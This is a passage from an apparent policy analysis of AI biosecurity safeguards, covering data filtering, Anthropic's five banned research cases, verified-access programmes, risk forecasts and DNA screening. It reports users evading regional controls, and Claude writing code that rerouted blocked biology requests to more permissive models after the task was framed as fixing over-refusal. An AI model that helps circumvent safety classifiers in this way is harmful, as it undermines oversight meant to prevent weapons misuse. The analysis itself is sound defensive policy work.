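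Project Glasswing also combined the delay with early access for defenders. Fable 5's launch setting delayed nearly everyone, including most people who work on vaccines and treatments. A vaccine researcher who has to wait for an open-weight model to catch up gets the same ability at the same time as the attacker. In a July letter quoted by CBS News, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models comparable to those the attackers use. Several signatories sell or release AI models. Their argument also applies to biology wherever the defender's work depends on the model.

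### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

Open developers could remove some of the hazard before release by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. A model that never saw the material has less knowledge for anyone to recover than one taught to refuse after training, which still has that knowledge. If the leading open developers filtered their data, *O* would fall for the affected subjects, and blocking those subjects in closed models would become more valuable.

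*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tests data filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The researchers trained models of up to three billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. The models became worse at handling viral proteins but no worse at handling others. The researchers estimate that someone could reverse this effect for less than $100, though the cost rises with model size, and their largest model was far smaller than GLM-5.2. They also cite earlier work on language models, in which recovering the lost ability took up to 305 million tokens of additional training. Filtering may therefore hold up better in large chatbots than in small specialised models.

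*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tests only one model, Evo 2, which is among the few open-weight biology models whose developers filtered the training data for safety. In some circumstances, the model still acquired abilities the filtering was meant to prevent, or users could restore them afterwards. The researchers see some value in filtering but warn against relying on it alone.

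Filtering also runs into the problem of borderline content. If a developer filters out only the most dangerous topics, the model keeps general research skill, which Anthropic believes a skilled team could apply to harmless-looking parts of a project. Filtering out all of virology makes the model worse for every virologist who downloads it. Anthropic could loosen Fable 5's classifier two months after launch, but a developer who has filtered too much has to train the model again. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on biology tasks, discusses a compromise in which developers leave especially dual-use abilities out of widely available models and offer them separately to accredited researchers.

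All of this depends on developers who may not want to filter. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, a policy paper on open-weight models, identifies China as the leading distributor of such models in 2026, so American companies and regulators have limited influence over what goes into them. Attackers can choose whichever model helps them most, so one capable model released without filtering is enough to defeat the purpose of other developers' filtering.

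## Five groups of researchers banned by Anthropic in 2026

A company can monitor what people ask the models it hosts, but nobody can monitor what they ask a model they have downloaded. In September 2026, Anthropic drew on its records for *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which describes five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believes that no company had published evidence of this kind before. Unlike the trials and benchmarks, the cases involve people with real projects and, in some cases, real laboratories. But Anthropic could not tell whether any of them wanted a weapon.

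### Who the users were and what they wanted

In all five cases, the users bypassed the controls that block Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic withholds the names of the countries and institutions. It describes the users as working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm. Two cases involve intermediaries that gave many customers access to Claude, and the other three each centre on a single researcher.

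In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. Such research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. This worried Anthropic enough to investigate further, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange about the application. Investigators found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and informed governments and other AI companies. The platform's operator regained access within days.

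Also in May, Anthropic found a researcher studying how avian influenza adapts to mammals and causes severe disease. Over several weeks, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about planning studies, analysing data, prioritising experiments and writing up the work. The project was at a very early stage, but data in the conversations suggested the research group probably had samples of the virus. Anthropic doesn't explain how it found the researcher.

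Another account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The application came from a state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities and concerned orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. The project's stated aim was to find genes whose removal makes a virus less harmful.

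The remaining two researchers worked on toxins, which can't spread from person to person. One catalogued venom molecules and built software to design new versions of them, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other medicines. The other redesigned several toxins under a national research programme and told Claude to describe some of them vaguely in progress reports. Anthropic banned both in May for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude.

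### Weapon or ordinary science?

Every project had a plausible peaceful purpose. Research on how avian influenza adapts to mammals can help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, and a weakened virus can be a step towards a vaccine. Botulinum toxin, which several countries once pursued as a weapon, now treats migraines. The links to state and military institutions are ambiguous too, since armed forces also fund research that protects their soldiers from disease.

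In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Klein still found gain-of-function research at a military institution concerning. Anthropic shut down the accounts because missing a real weapons project could have severe consequences.

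Even an honest answer from the user might not have settled the matter. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet programme that employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research because nobody had told them the programme's goal. A scientist in a similar programme today could describe a project truthfully and still mislead a classifier.

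Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the document before publication, told Volz that it showed "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, but Anthropic had not established that any of the users were developing weapons. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that Anthropic found about 35 research efforts "with potentially concerning activity" in 30 days of data. Anthropic says the search covered activity associated with adversarial state institutions, and that most of what it found was ordinary civilian science.

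This uncertainty limits what any threshold can do. If a vaccine group in a country Anthropic serves had asked for the same help with the same orthopoxvirus application, a classifier that reads only the text would have given both requests the same score, so any threshold would have blocked both or allowed both. Better training would not help, because any difference between the two groups isn't in the text. Anthropic similarly says that for highly technical dual-use research, a classifier can't "simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm".

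### What the classifiers contributed

Anthropic treats classifiers, regional restrictions, account bans and human investigation as separate safeguards, and the five cases show them working in different combinations.

| Project | What the biology classifier did | What else Anthropic learned or used |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya | Blocked all requests about the application | Investigators traced the platform and its other users |
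| Avian influenza | Kept the work on weaker models, according to Anthropic | The researcher had concealed their location and identity |
| Orthopoxviruses | Let the application through | Login records linked the reseller to a banned network |
| Venoms | Let most of the work through, by design | The researcher's messages revealed state support |
| Toxin redesign | Let most of the work through, by design | Progress reports described the national programme |

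The chikungunya case is the clearest success for a classifier. The classifier blocked help with the application, and the block alerted Anthropic to a platform it might otherwise have missed. Under Fable 5's launch setting, Anthropic might have overlooked the alert among blocks on harmless questions.

The research continued after the block. Anthropic later found that Claude had edited some of the project's scientific documents, which described the changes to the virus as a loss of function instead of a gain. The platform also began sending biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer had presented the task as a fix for excessive refusals. This is one of the few documented cases of blocked biology users moving to another model, and it suggests that much of the protection from a single company's classifier can disappear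 within weeks.

In the avian influenza case, Anthropic says its classifiers confined the researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to its weakest and least guarded class of models. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) repeats this explanation. It is plausible, but Anthropic does not report how many attempts to use stronger models were blocked, and the researcher may also have preferred weaker models because they cost less. If Anthropic is right, the classifiers made the help worse but did not stop it. Anthropic calls the help "primarily clerical", an odd description of help with designing studies and choosing experiments, though these older models were probably much worse at such tasks than newer ones.

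These cases involved older, narrow classifiers, so their successes are evidence for blocking plainly dangerous research, not for Fable 5's stricter setting. Anthropic says that none of the biology cases involved Fable or Mythos models, but this doesn't show that the strict setting kept such users away, because four of the five cases came to light in May, before Fable 5 launched on June 9.

Only the orthopoxvirus application, written with Opus 5, definitely came after Fable 5's launch. The customer may have avoided Fable 5 because of its classifier or its price, or may have used whatever model the reseller offered. In Anthropic's apps, Fable 5's strict classifier would probably have passed the request to Opus 5 anyway, which wrote the application without difficulty.

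A strict classifier on all of Anthropic's models, with no fallback, would probably have blocked most of the work in all five cases. It would also have blocked researchers who study viruses to make vaccines or venoms to make painkillers. The chikungunya platform had already shown that users could get their answers from another company.

### Judging the account instead of the request

Anthropic learned most of what worried it from outside the individual requests. It looked at where users were, how they had opened their accounts, which institutions they worked for and what they had said in other conversations. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, shows why this can help where a threshold can't:

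*odds after the evidence* = *odds before* × *L*<sub>request</sub> × *L*<sub>account</sub>

Each *L* is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common a piece of evidence is among people working on weapons than among everyone else who asks similar questions. The formula assumes that the two kinds of evidence are independent within each group. If a weapons scientist and a vaccine scientist send the same request, *L*<sub>request</sub> is 1 and reading the request more closely doesn't change the odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 10,000 people asking for a kind of help is working on a weapon, and that a certain pattern of account behaviour is 50 times as common among people working on weapons as among the rest. A person who shows this pattern then has about a one in 200 chance of working on a weapon.

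That is a large improvement, but 199 of every 200 people who show the pattern would still be innocent. The true likelihood ratio for concealment could also be much lower than 50, because a scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to conceal their location to use Claude for anything, including a cancer study or homework. Anthropic found many civilian projects in its 30-day search, which suggests that harmless users in such countries often conceal their location.

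Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says that staff review an account after a detection tool, a partner or a public source flags it. Investigators can read weeks of conversation together, while a filter may judge only a single exchange. In the venom case, they compared the researcher's work with official concerns about weapons research in that location. This takes time and happens mostly after Claude has answered, so investigations and immediate blocks protect against different things.

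All of these users got past the regional rules, but the rules gave Anthropic a simple reason to ban them. It could close the two toxin researchers' accounts without deciding whether they were working on weapons. A scientist in a permitted country, with a real name and a respected employer, could have asked the same questions without breaking these rules. Anthropic concludes that it needs to verify users of its most capable biology tools and keep enough data to detect misuse.

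### Trained people with laboratories

The novices in the 2025 wet-lab trial mostly failed at the lab work, whatever help they had. The people in these cases were scientists, and several seem to have had laboratories and samples, so a lack of tacit knowledge is much less of an obstacle for them. They can also manage better than novices without a chatbot, so it is unclear whether Claude's help makes more or less difference to them than to novices.

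Claude arguably added little. Scientists wrote grant applications and analysed data long before chatbots existed, and the chikungunya research continued after the classifier blocked help with the application. The avian influenza researcher used old models that Anthropic judges incapable of expert-level biology. These users went to some trouble to reach Claude, which suggests that they valued it, but they may have valued it only for saving time.

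A counterargument is that trained people can do more with the same answer than untrained people can, as Anthropic's expert tests of Mythos 5 suggested. A model might also change which experiments a group does, and one well-chosen experiment can help the group more than months of faster paperwork.

If the benefit is mainly speed, its size depends on how much of the project a model can accelerate. Let *p* be the share of the project's time that goes on such tasks, and *s* how many times faster the model makes them:

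*new duration* = *old duration* × (1 − *p* + *p* / *s*)

Suppose a project takes three years. If writing and analysis take 10% of that time and a model does them instantly, the project finishes less than four months early. If a model instead makes half the work five times faster, the project finishes about 14 months early. The first example resembles the editorial help in the chikungunya case. The second is closer to what might happen if a model designed molecules and planned experiments, as in the toxin cases, though nobody has measured how much time Claude saved there.

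Claude seems to have given the groups modest help so far, because the researchers could have done most of the tasks themselves. The toxin projects are the most likely exceptions, since Claude took part in the research itself. Anthropic says the dual-use projects it has seen range from document curation to "true research assistance and acceleration", but it doesn't say how many are at each end.

### State weapons programmes

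These cases would be more worrying if states were still developing biological weapons. In its annual threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) judges that adversary states probably maintain offensive chemical and biological programmes. It thinks China, North Korea and Russia probably have the knowledge and capability to produce and use traditional pathogens and toxins. It says most states with chemical or biological programmes have developed these weapons for limited purposes, such as targeted killings and special operations, but some have also pursued or expanded large-scale battlefield capabilities.

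The assessment warns that advances in biotechnology could lead to new biological threats, but it doesn't connect AI to biological weapons. Its section on AI says only that AI could help design weapons in general. The U.S. Department of State (2025) was more specific in a report on arms-control compliance, prepared with the concurrence of the Director of National Intelligence. The Maine Wire (2025) quotes the report's judgement that China "probably is capable of using publicly available" AI tools for work related to biological weapons. The Washington Times (2025) says China's military already uses AI in such research, a stronger claim than the quoted sentence supports.

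Other specialists advise caution about state programmes. CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, summarises an article in which Glenn Cross and Seth Carus argue that advances in biotechnology don't automatically produce new national weapons programmes, because governments also need a reason to want such weapons. The Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter, accuses the US intelligence director's office of spreading Russian disinformation in June about American-funded laboratories. The accusation is a reason to look for other confirmation of the office's March assessment, though it doesn't show that the assessment was wrong.

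If the official assessment is right, it is a reason to take the five cases seriously, but it only partly supports strict thresholds. Anthropic's narrow classifiers are meant to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. A state that wants a toxin for an assassination is a different threat, and the classifiers did little to hinder the two toxin projects. Fable 5's stricter rules cover toxicology and molecular design, but a state laboratory could use a fallback model, a competitor's model or an open-weight one instead.

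### How far five selected cases can go

Anthropic wrote the case studies about its own platform, and outsiders can't read the conversations. Weber and Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reviewed the text before publication. Monarez told Volz that the text gave real-world support to concerns about covert use of AI. But neither Volz nor Anthropic indicates that the reviewers checked the underlying records.

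Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it sells access to its models and plans to offer vetted scientists looser safeguards. However, the account is more credible because it includes details that embarrass the company, such as the operator's quick return and Claude's work on the code that redirected blocked requests.

A bigger problem is how the examples were selected. Anthropic says they are the most notable and novel activity it found, rather than typical misuse, so they can't show how common such projects are among biologists who use Claude. They also leave out anyone who avoided detection, which a careful weapons developer is more likely to do than a careless one. Anthropic has studied 832 accounts that it banned for hacking over a year and classified their techniques using a standard database, but it has published nothing comparable for biology.

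The cases also lack a comparison group, such as a sample of similar research by scientists whose purposes are well established, so they don't show whether the five projects were unusual. Little is known about what the bans achieved, because only the chikungunya project has much follow-up, and it continued. If none of the users wanted a weapon, the bans prevented no attack, though they may have reduced the risk of a laboratory accident. Even if a user did want one, the cases don't show that losing access to Claude was enough to stop the work.

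Anthropic could test part of its argument by asking biosecurity experts to tell apart two sets of conversations with all names, locations and institutions removed. One set would come from banned accounts and the other from established vaccine and drug researchers working on similar subjects. A stricter threshold would have little chance of separating the sets if the experts couldn't, but if they could, the requests would contain differences that a better classifier could learn. Anthropic could also publish the number of biology investigations it opens and the share that find nothing concerning, which would show how many ordinary scientists come under suspicion for each case like these.

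## Verified access for biologists: an alternative to one threshold for everyone

Under verified access, a developer keeps a strict setting for the public and gives a looser one to people or institutions it has vetted. The looser setting still blocks plainly dangerous requests, so vetting mainly affects borderline content. SecureBio recommends this kind of arrangement, and Anthropic and OpenAI both offered versions of it in 2026.

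### How vetting changes the trade

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict setting would block 100,000 professional biology requests and ten malicious ones each month that a lenient setting would answer. Vetted users send 80% of those professional requests and one of the ten malicious ones.

| Setting (invented figures) | Professional requests blocked | Malicious requests stopped | Harmless blocks per malicious request stopped |
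|---|---|---|---|
| Strict for everyone | 100,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Strict for the public, lenient for vetted users | 20,000 | 9 | about 2,200 |

Exempting the vetted users removes four-fifths of the cost and gives up a tenth of the protection. More generally, let *q* be the share of the professional requests that come from vetted users, and *m* their share of the malicious ones. The exemption multiplies the number of harmless blocks per malicious request stopped by:

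(1 − *q*) / (1 − *m*)

This is an improvement whenever *m* is smaller than *q*. In the example, it is 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22.

Counting malicious requests may understate the danger from vetted users, because they are more likely to have a laboratory and the skill to use an answer. If the one malicious request from a vetted user were 36 times as dangerous as each of the other nine, vetted users would account for 80% of the danger as well as 80% of the professional requests. Exempting them would then be no more justified than exempting people at random.

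The total also doesn't show who would still be affected by the strict setting. Suppose 1,000 biologists sent the 100,000 requests. If 200 vetted scientists sent 400 each and the other 800 biologists sent 25 each, the programme would lift the strict setting for 80% of the requests, but 80% of the biologists would face the same blocks as before.

### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Fable 5 still routes professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. For scientists who need more access, Anthropic set up the Life Sciences Verification Program (LSVP) in partnership with the US government. Anthropic says the program gives life-science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are more permissive for biology.

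The first participants had enrolled by September 1, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. They could use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research and development, while all its other safeguards stayed in place. A vetted biologist therefore gets no extra help with hacking, which a separate Anthropic programme covers. Only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 then, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to add more domestic and international partners.

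By mid-November, life-science researchers could apply to the LSVP themselves, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for a newer model. Most biologists had to wait more than twelve weeks after Fable 5's launch before they could apply. Neither the September post nor the November page includes the number of people or organisations admitted, the share of applicants rejected, the usual waiting time, a list of excluded countries or an explanation of what Anthropic checks.

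Anthropic's own results give some idea of what vetted scientists gain. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had designed binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target. Designing a binder is often an early step towards a drug. Outside laboratories tested the designs for 12 targets, and nearly half worked, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. One target was a protein from Nipah virus, a dangerous pathogen. Fable 5.1 would send a request for this kind of work to an Opus model.

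It is less clear how much a biologist loses by working with Opus. On a 24-hour binder-design test, Anthropic reports scores of 85.1% for Mythos 5.2, 79.1% for Mythos 5.1 and 82.6% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. If Opus 5.5's ordinary safeguards block such tasks, loosening them may help a protein designer more than access to the newest Mythos model. The benefit to patients is further off. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) noted in April that no drug designed entirely by AI had passed phase 3 trials, the last large tests before approval.

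### OpenAI's graded access

One of OpenAI's several access programmes is for select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. In the help page *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" doing beneficial work. The company considers the institutions' biosafety and security controls and how they plan to use the models. Approved institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still monitors for abuse and blocks content associated with weaponisation or other acute risks.

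OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes another tier, which covers the company's mainline models. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and their research must fit their institution's mission. OpenAI's most capable biology models belong to a separate family, GPT-Rosalind. When OpenAI launched it in April, Axios reported that it would go only to organisations that work on improving human health, do legitimate research and maintain strong security. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two levels of access to that family, each with its own safeguards and approval.

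| OpenAI programme | Who can apply | What approval gives |
|---|---|---|
| Special Access | Select institutions with service agreements | More detailed answers on dual-use topics |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations with a verified identity and a suitable research purpose | Mainline models for approved biology work |
| Rosalind Discovery | Organisations with Enterprise or Business agreements | An older specialised model for everyday research, under stricter monitoring |
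| Rosalind Research | The same organisations, after a separate review | Newer specialised models for frontier research |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | Laboratories at US universities | GPT-Rosalind without API access |

These tiers let OpenAI match its safeguards to the work. A bioinformatician who needs help with sequencing data can use Discovery without passing the review for frontier research. But each extra tier adds a decision about who qualifies, and an organisation that has passed one review may have to start again for the next. Like Anthropic, OpenAI publishes no admission figures or approval times on these pages.

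### Who the programmes leave out

These programmes suit large, established institutions best. To join Trusted Access for Biology Research, an organisation must confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, baseline controls against insider threats and a named person responsible for monitoring those threats. OpenAI's examples of these controls are periodic access reviews and separation of duties. A pharmaceutical company probably has all of this already, but a laboratory of four people can hardly separate duties. Most customers must also agree to cover OpenAI's costs if someone sues over use that breaks the terms, which could deter a small non-profit.

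Price is a smaller obstacle than it might seem. For a million tokens, Anthropic's prices for Mythos 5.2 start at $8 when the model reads them and $40 when it writes them, less than the company charged the public for Fable 5.1 in September. OpenAI offers university laboratories free seats through its academic plan, and its *Rosalind Biodefense Program* provides free API use for defensive projects such as disease surveillance. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, access also extends to qualified government public health and research institutions.

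Free credits don't help researchers much if the safeguards stay the same. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered researchers up to $50,000 in credits per project, but biologists and chemists could spend them only on Opus-class models, so their main obstacle was getting approval for other models.

Students face fewer blocks than they did at Fable 5's launch, because the August revision unblocked most coursework. OpenAI lists institutionally supervised education among the approved uses of its biology tier, so a graduate student in an approved laboratory may get access through a supervisor. Under OpenAI's academic plan, the head of the laboratory has to apply, so a student whose supervisor never does can't get access. A university email address alone doesn't extend an existing approval to other departments.

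Researchers in poorer countries have the strongest complaint. OpenAI's academic plan covers only US universities, and the LSVP began with US organisations. Most recent Nipah outbreaks have been in Bangladesh and India, yet in September a scientist there could not have used Mythos 5.1 to design a Nipah binder, as Anthropic had just done. Developers can reply that they should start where they can check identities and affiliations reliably, and that scientists elsewhere still have the fallback models. That reply justifies a short delay better than a permanent exclusion, and it becomes less convincing as open-weight models improve.

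### A credential does not prove intent

The best-known warning about insiders is the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States. The US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army research institute, had sent them. Ivins died in 2008 before any trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the department was right, almost any verification programme would have admitted the attacker, because he had a verifiable identity, a respected employer and a defensive research project.

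The Ivins case is weaker evidence about chatbots. An anthrax specialist with a laboratory and samples needs little help from a model, so denying him access to one would probably have changed nothing. The more worrying insider is a scientist skilled in one field who needs help in another. Anthropic's crop-protection exercise suggests that a model can supply the missing expertise, so such an insider would gain much more from the looser setting than Ivins would have.

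The risk of admitting someone who would misuse the access also grows with the size of the programme. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that one vetted scientist in 100,000 would try to do so. A programme with 1,000 members would have about a 1% chance of including at least one such person, and a programme with 100,000 members would have about a 63% chance. Critics who call the programmes too exclusive therefore want the opposite change from critics who worry about insiders, unless better vetting lowers the rate of attempted misuse.

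Vetting can also fail when an institution conceals its purpose. Several researchers whom Anthropic banned in 2026 apparently had real posts at state-linked institutions, so checking their affiliations might have confirmed their claims. Limiting access to US organisations would have kept them out, but only because of their location. If the LSVP expands abroad, Anthropic will have to judge foreign institutions directly.

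Developers can still monitor users after granting them access. OpenAI requires customers to report suspected misuse within 24 hours and forbids them to share GPT-Rosalind with outside users. The ban is aimed at arrangements like the reseller's account in Anthropic's 2026 cases. Vetted users are also easier to trace than anonymous ones, which may deter some of them from misuse.

Anthropic keeps conversations with Mythos models for 30 days by default so that it can monitor them. For companies that want more privacy, it is developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the data in the customer's cloud storage. Automated monitoring still runs there, but by default the customer does any human review. This may work well against one dishonest employee, but it would work badly if the people reviewing the alerts were involved in the misuse. By default, Anthropic's investigators would also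 be unable to read the conversations themselves, as they had done with the banned accounts.

### Companies as judges of science

Verified access gives AI companies a say in who can use the best tools for biology. OpenAI can suspend or end a customer's access to its biology tier at its sole discretion and without a refund. Anthropic's rules for its free research credits, a separate scheme from the LSVP, include a biosecurity assessment of each application and make the company's judging decisions "final and binding". Scientists rejected by a company may never learn whether the problem was their research, their institution or a missing document.

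Anthropic also has its own interests in biology. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that the company has built a wet lab in the San Francisco Bay Area and plans to do early-stage drug research on diseases that pharmaceutical companies find unprofitable. A spokesperson said the lab was not specifically for drug discovery. Even so, a biotechnology start-up might hesitate to describe an unpublished project to a company that could become a competitor. This potential conflict of interest doesn't show that Anthropic has misused anyone's application.

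A company that applies one strict setting to everyone still decides which science its model will support. Verified access at least lets a scientist present a case. Companies could make the process fairer by publishing their criteria, explaining rejections and letting an outside body hear appeals. They could also rely more on the biosafety committees that already review risky work at many institutions. OpenAI goes some way towards this by accepting only research that the applicant's institution has authorised.

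The US government's role in the LSVP gives Anthropic's choices some public authority, but it also exposes scientists to changes in government policy. After the export-control order of June 2026, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations only once the government had approved. A foreign laboratory that relied on such a model would have to consider that risk.

### From how strict to who qualifies

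Verified access could largely end the dispute over strictness for biologists at admitted institutions. The public classifier could block as much virology as Anthropic likes without affecting their work, provided the looser safeguards for verified users allow that work. Outsiders haven't yet shown that they do, but LatchBio or the RefusalBench team could rerun their tests through a vetted account and report how many professional tasks still fail.

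For everyone else, the dispute is about who qualifies. How much verified access helps depends heavily on *q*, the share of professional requests that vetted users send. If *q* is 80%, the strict public setting hinders science much less than it did at Fable 5's launch. If *q* is 5%, the strict setting still blocks 95,000 of the 100,000 requests in the example, and the programme helps little. Anthropic and OpenAI could estimate *q* from their own records by calculating the share of professional biology requests that come from vetted accounts.

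A programme that admits the most influential scientists could also make the public setting harder to change. Complaints from biologists were part of the pressure on Anthropic to narrow Fable 5's classifier in August. If the best-connected laboratories get their own access, the blocks will mainly affect students, small groups and scientists abroad, who have less influence over the company.

Verification is also weaker against the threat that led Anthropic to be strict. Skilled, well-funded teams are better placed than any novice to obtain a genuine affiliation or recruit someone who has one. A strict public threshold with an exception for verified users can stop such a team only if vetting and later monitoring detect it, or if the team is unwilling to risk the scrutiny that applying would bring.

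## The 2025 expert forecast and a break-even calculation

Even if vetted scientists get looser safeguards, developers must still decide how strict the safeguards should be for the public. That depends on how likely a catastrophic attack is and how much strict safeguards would reduce that likelihood. No trial or benchmark has measured either, so forecasters' judgement is the best evidence available.

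### What the forecasters predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a study from 2025. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change if AI models reached certain abilities, and if governments and companies took certain precautions.

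| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The 1.5% and 0.4% figures come from different scenarios, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of the precautions. The experts considered the precautions only in the influenza scenarios, where their estimate of the risk fell from 1.25% to 0.4%. On those figures, the precautions would remove about 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added.

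The study doesn't show how much of that reduction would come from strict classifier thresholds. Its model safeguards would require developers to keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against attempts to get round their refusals. The institute tested these safeguards together with DNA screening and didn't ask about blocking borderline content. A world with narrow classifiers, no open-weight frontier models and universal screening would meet all the conditions for the 0.4% estimate, but one with Fable 5's launch setting and today's open-weight models would not.

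Some of the experts had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, and they may worry about the subject more than most biologists do. But the superforecasters, who are generalists, gave similar answers.

A bigger problem with the 1.5% estimate is that forecasts did not rise to that level once its condition was met. Most participants thought AI would not match the top virologists on the VCT until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. If the conditional forecast was right, the estimate for 2028 should then have risen to about 1.5%. The institute's next survey, which began after that discovery, again found a median of 0.3%. It had different participants, and some may have expected better safeguards by 2028. Still, the result suggests that forecasters don't raise their risk estimates fivefold when a model actually achieves a high VCT score.

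### Later estimates

Parry and colleagues ran that next survey alongside the 2025 wet-lab trial. Three months after their first forecasts, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned how poorly the novices had done and forecast again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

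The forecasters' disagreement matters more than the small drop. In the first round, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The range narrowed in the second round, after they had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. They may have been better informed by then, but people also tend to move towards a group's opinion when they see it.

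Because the forecasts also cover accidents, the baseline includes some risk that a classifier aimed at malicious users would do little to reduce.

A broader survey from 2026 produced much higher numbers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which 272 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities by 2030 at 12%, or more than 20% without efforts to reduce the risk. These figures aren't comparable with the forecasts for 2028 because they cover several years and many kinds of harm, and $100 billion of damage is enough to count as a catastrophe even if nobody dies.

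### Screening DNA orders

DNA synthesis screening, the other precaution in the 2025 study, applies to physical material rather than information. Laboratories often buy custom DNA and RNA from companies that make it to order. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, a company that screens orders compares each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, looks into the customer, and then fills, delays or rejects the order.

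A screening company, like a cloud laboratory's operator, has better evidence to work from than a chatbot's classifier does, because it knows what the customer wants to make and where to ship it. Screening should therefore be able to stop more attackers than a classifier for each scientist it inconveniences, though nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

For years, American companies screened synthetic DNA orders voluntarily. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy that makes screening compulsory for orders from anyone who receives federal money for life-science research. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, these buyers will have to use certified suppliers, which must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and use screening software that a federal standards agency has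 tested. New benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Privately funded laboratories and individuals are free to buy elsewhere. Bills in both houses of Congress could close that gap, but neither has passed. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language article based on reporting by *Science*, gives three American specialists' reactions. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that the standards agency will have enough money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the policy will make misuse harder, though some of its wording is vague and a determined attacker could look for gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy applies only in the United States and leaves older machines in use.

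About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk, so a customer refused in one country may be able to order from another. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about the international effect, because foreign companies that want American customers may adopt American standards without a treaty.

Screening is also better at catching known threats than new ones. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists of dangerous sequences will not be enough if people can easily design new organisms, a capability it considers well beyond today's AI. This limits how much screening can replace a strict classifier, because Fable 5's strict setting was a response to concern about new weapons, while DNA screening and Anthropic's narrow classifiers both mainly guard against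 known ones.

### RAND's layers and what they leave for a strict threshold

In August 2026, RAND proposed a strategy of nine measures. Three limit access to dangerous information and AI tools, using methods such as managed access and safeguards for open models. One expands the screening of products and customers. Two detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI models and sharing warning signs between companies and governments. The last three are meant to deter attacks through early warning, tracing attacks to their source, and responding quickly to outbreaks.

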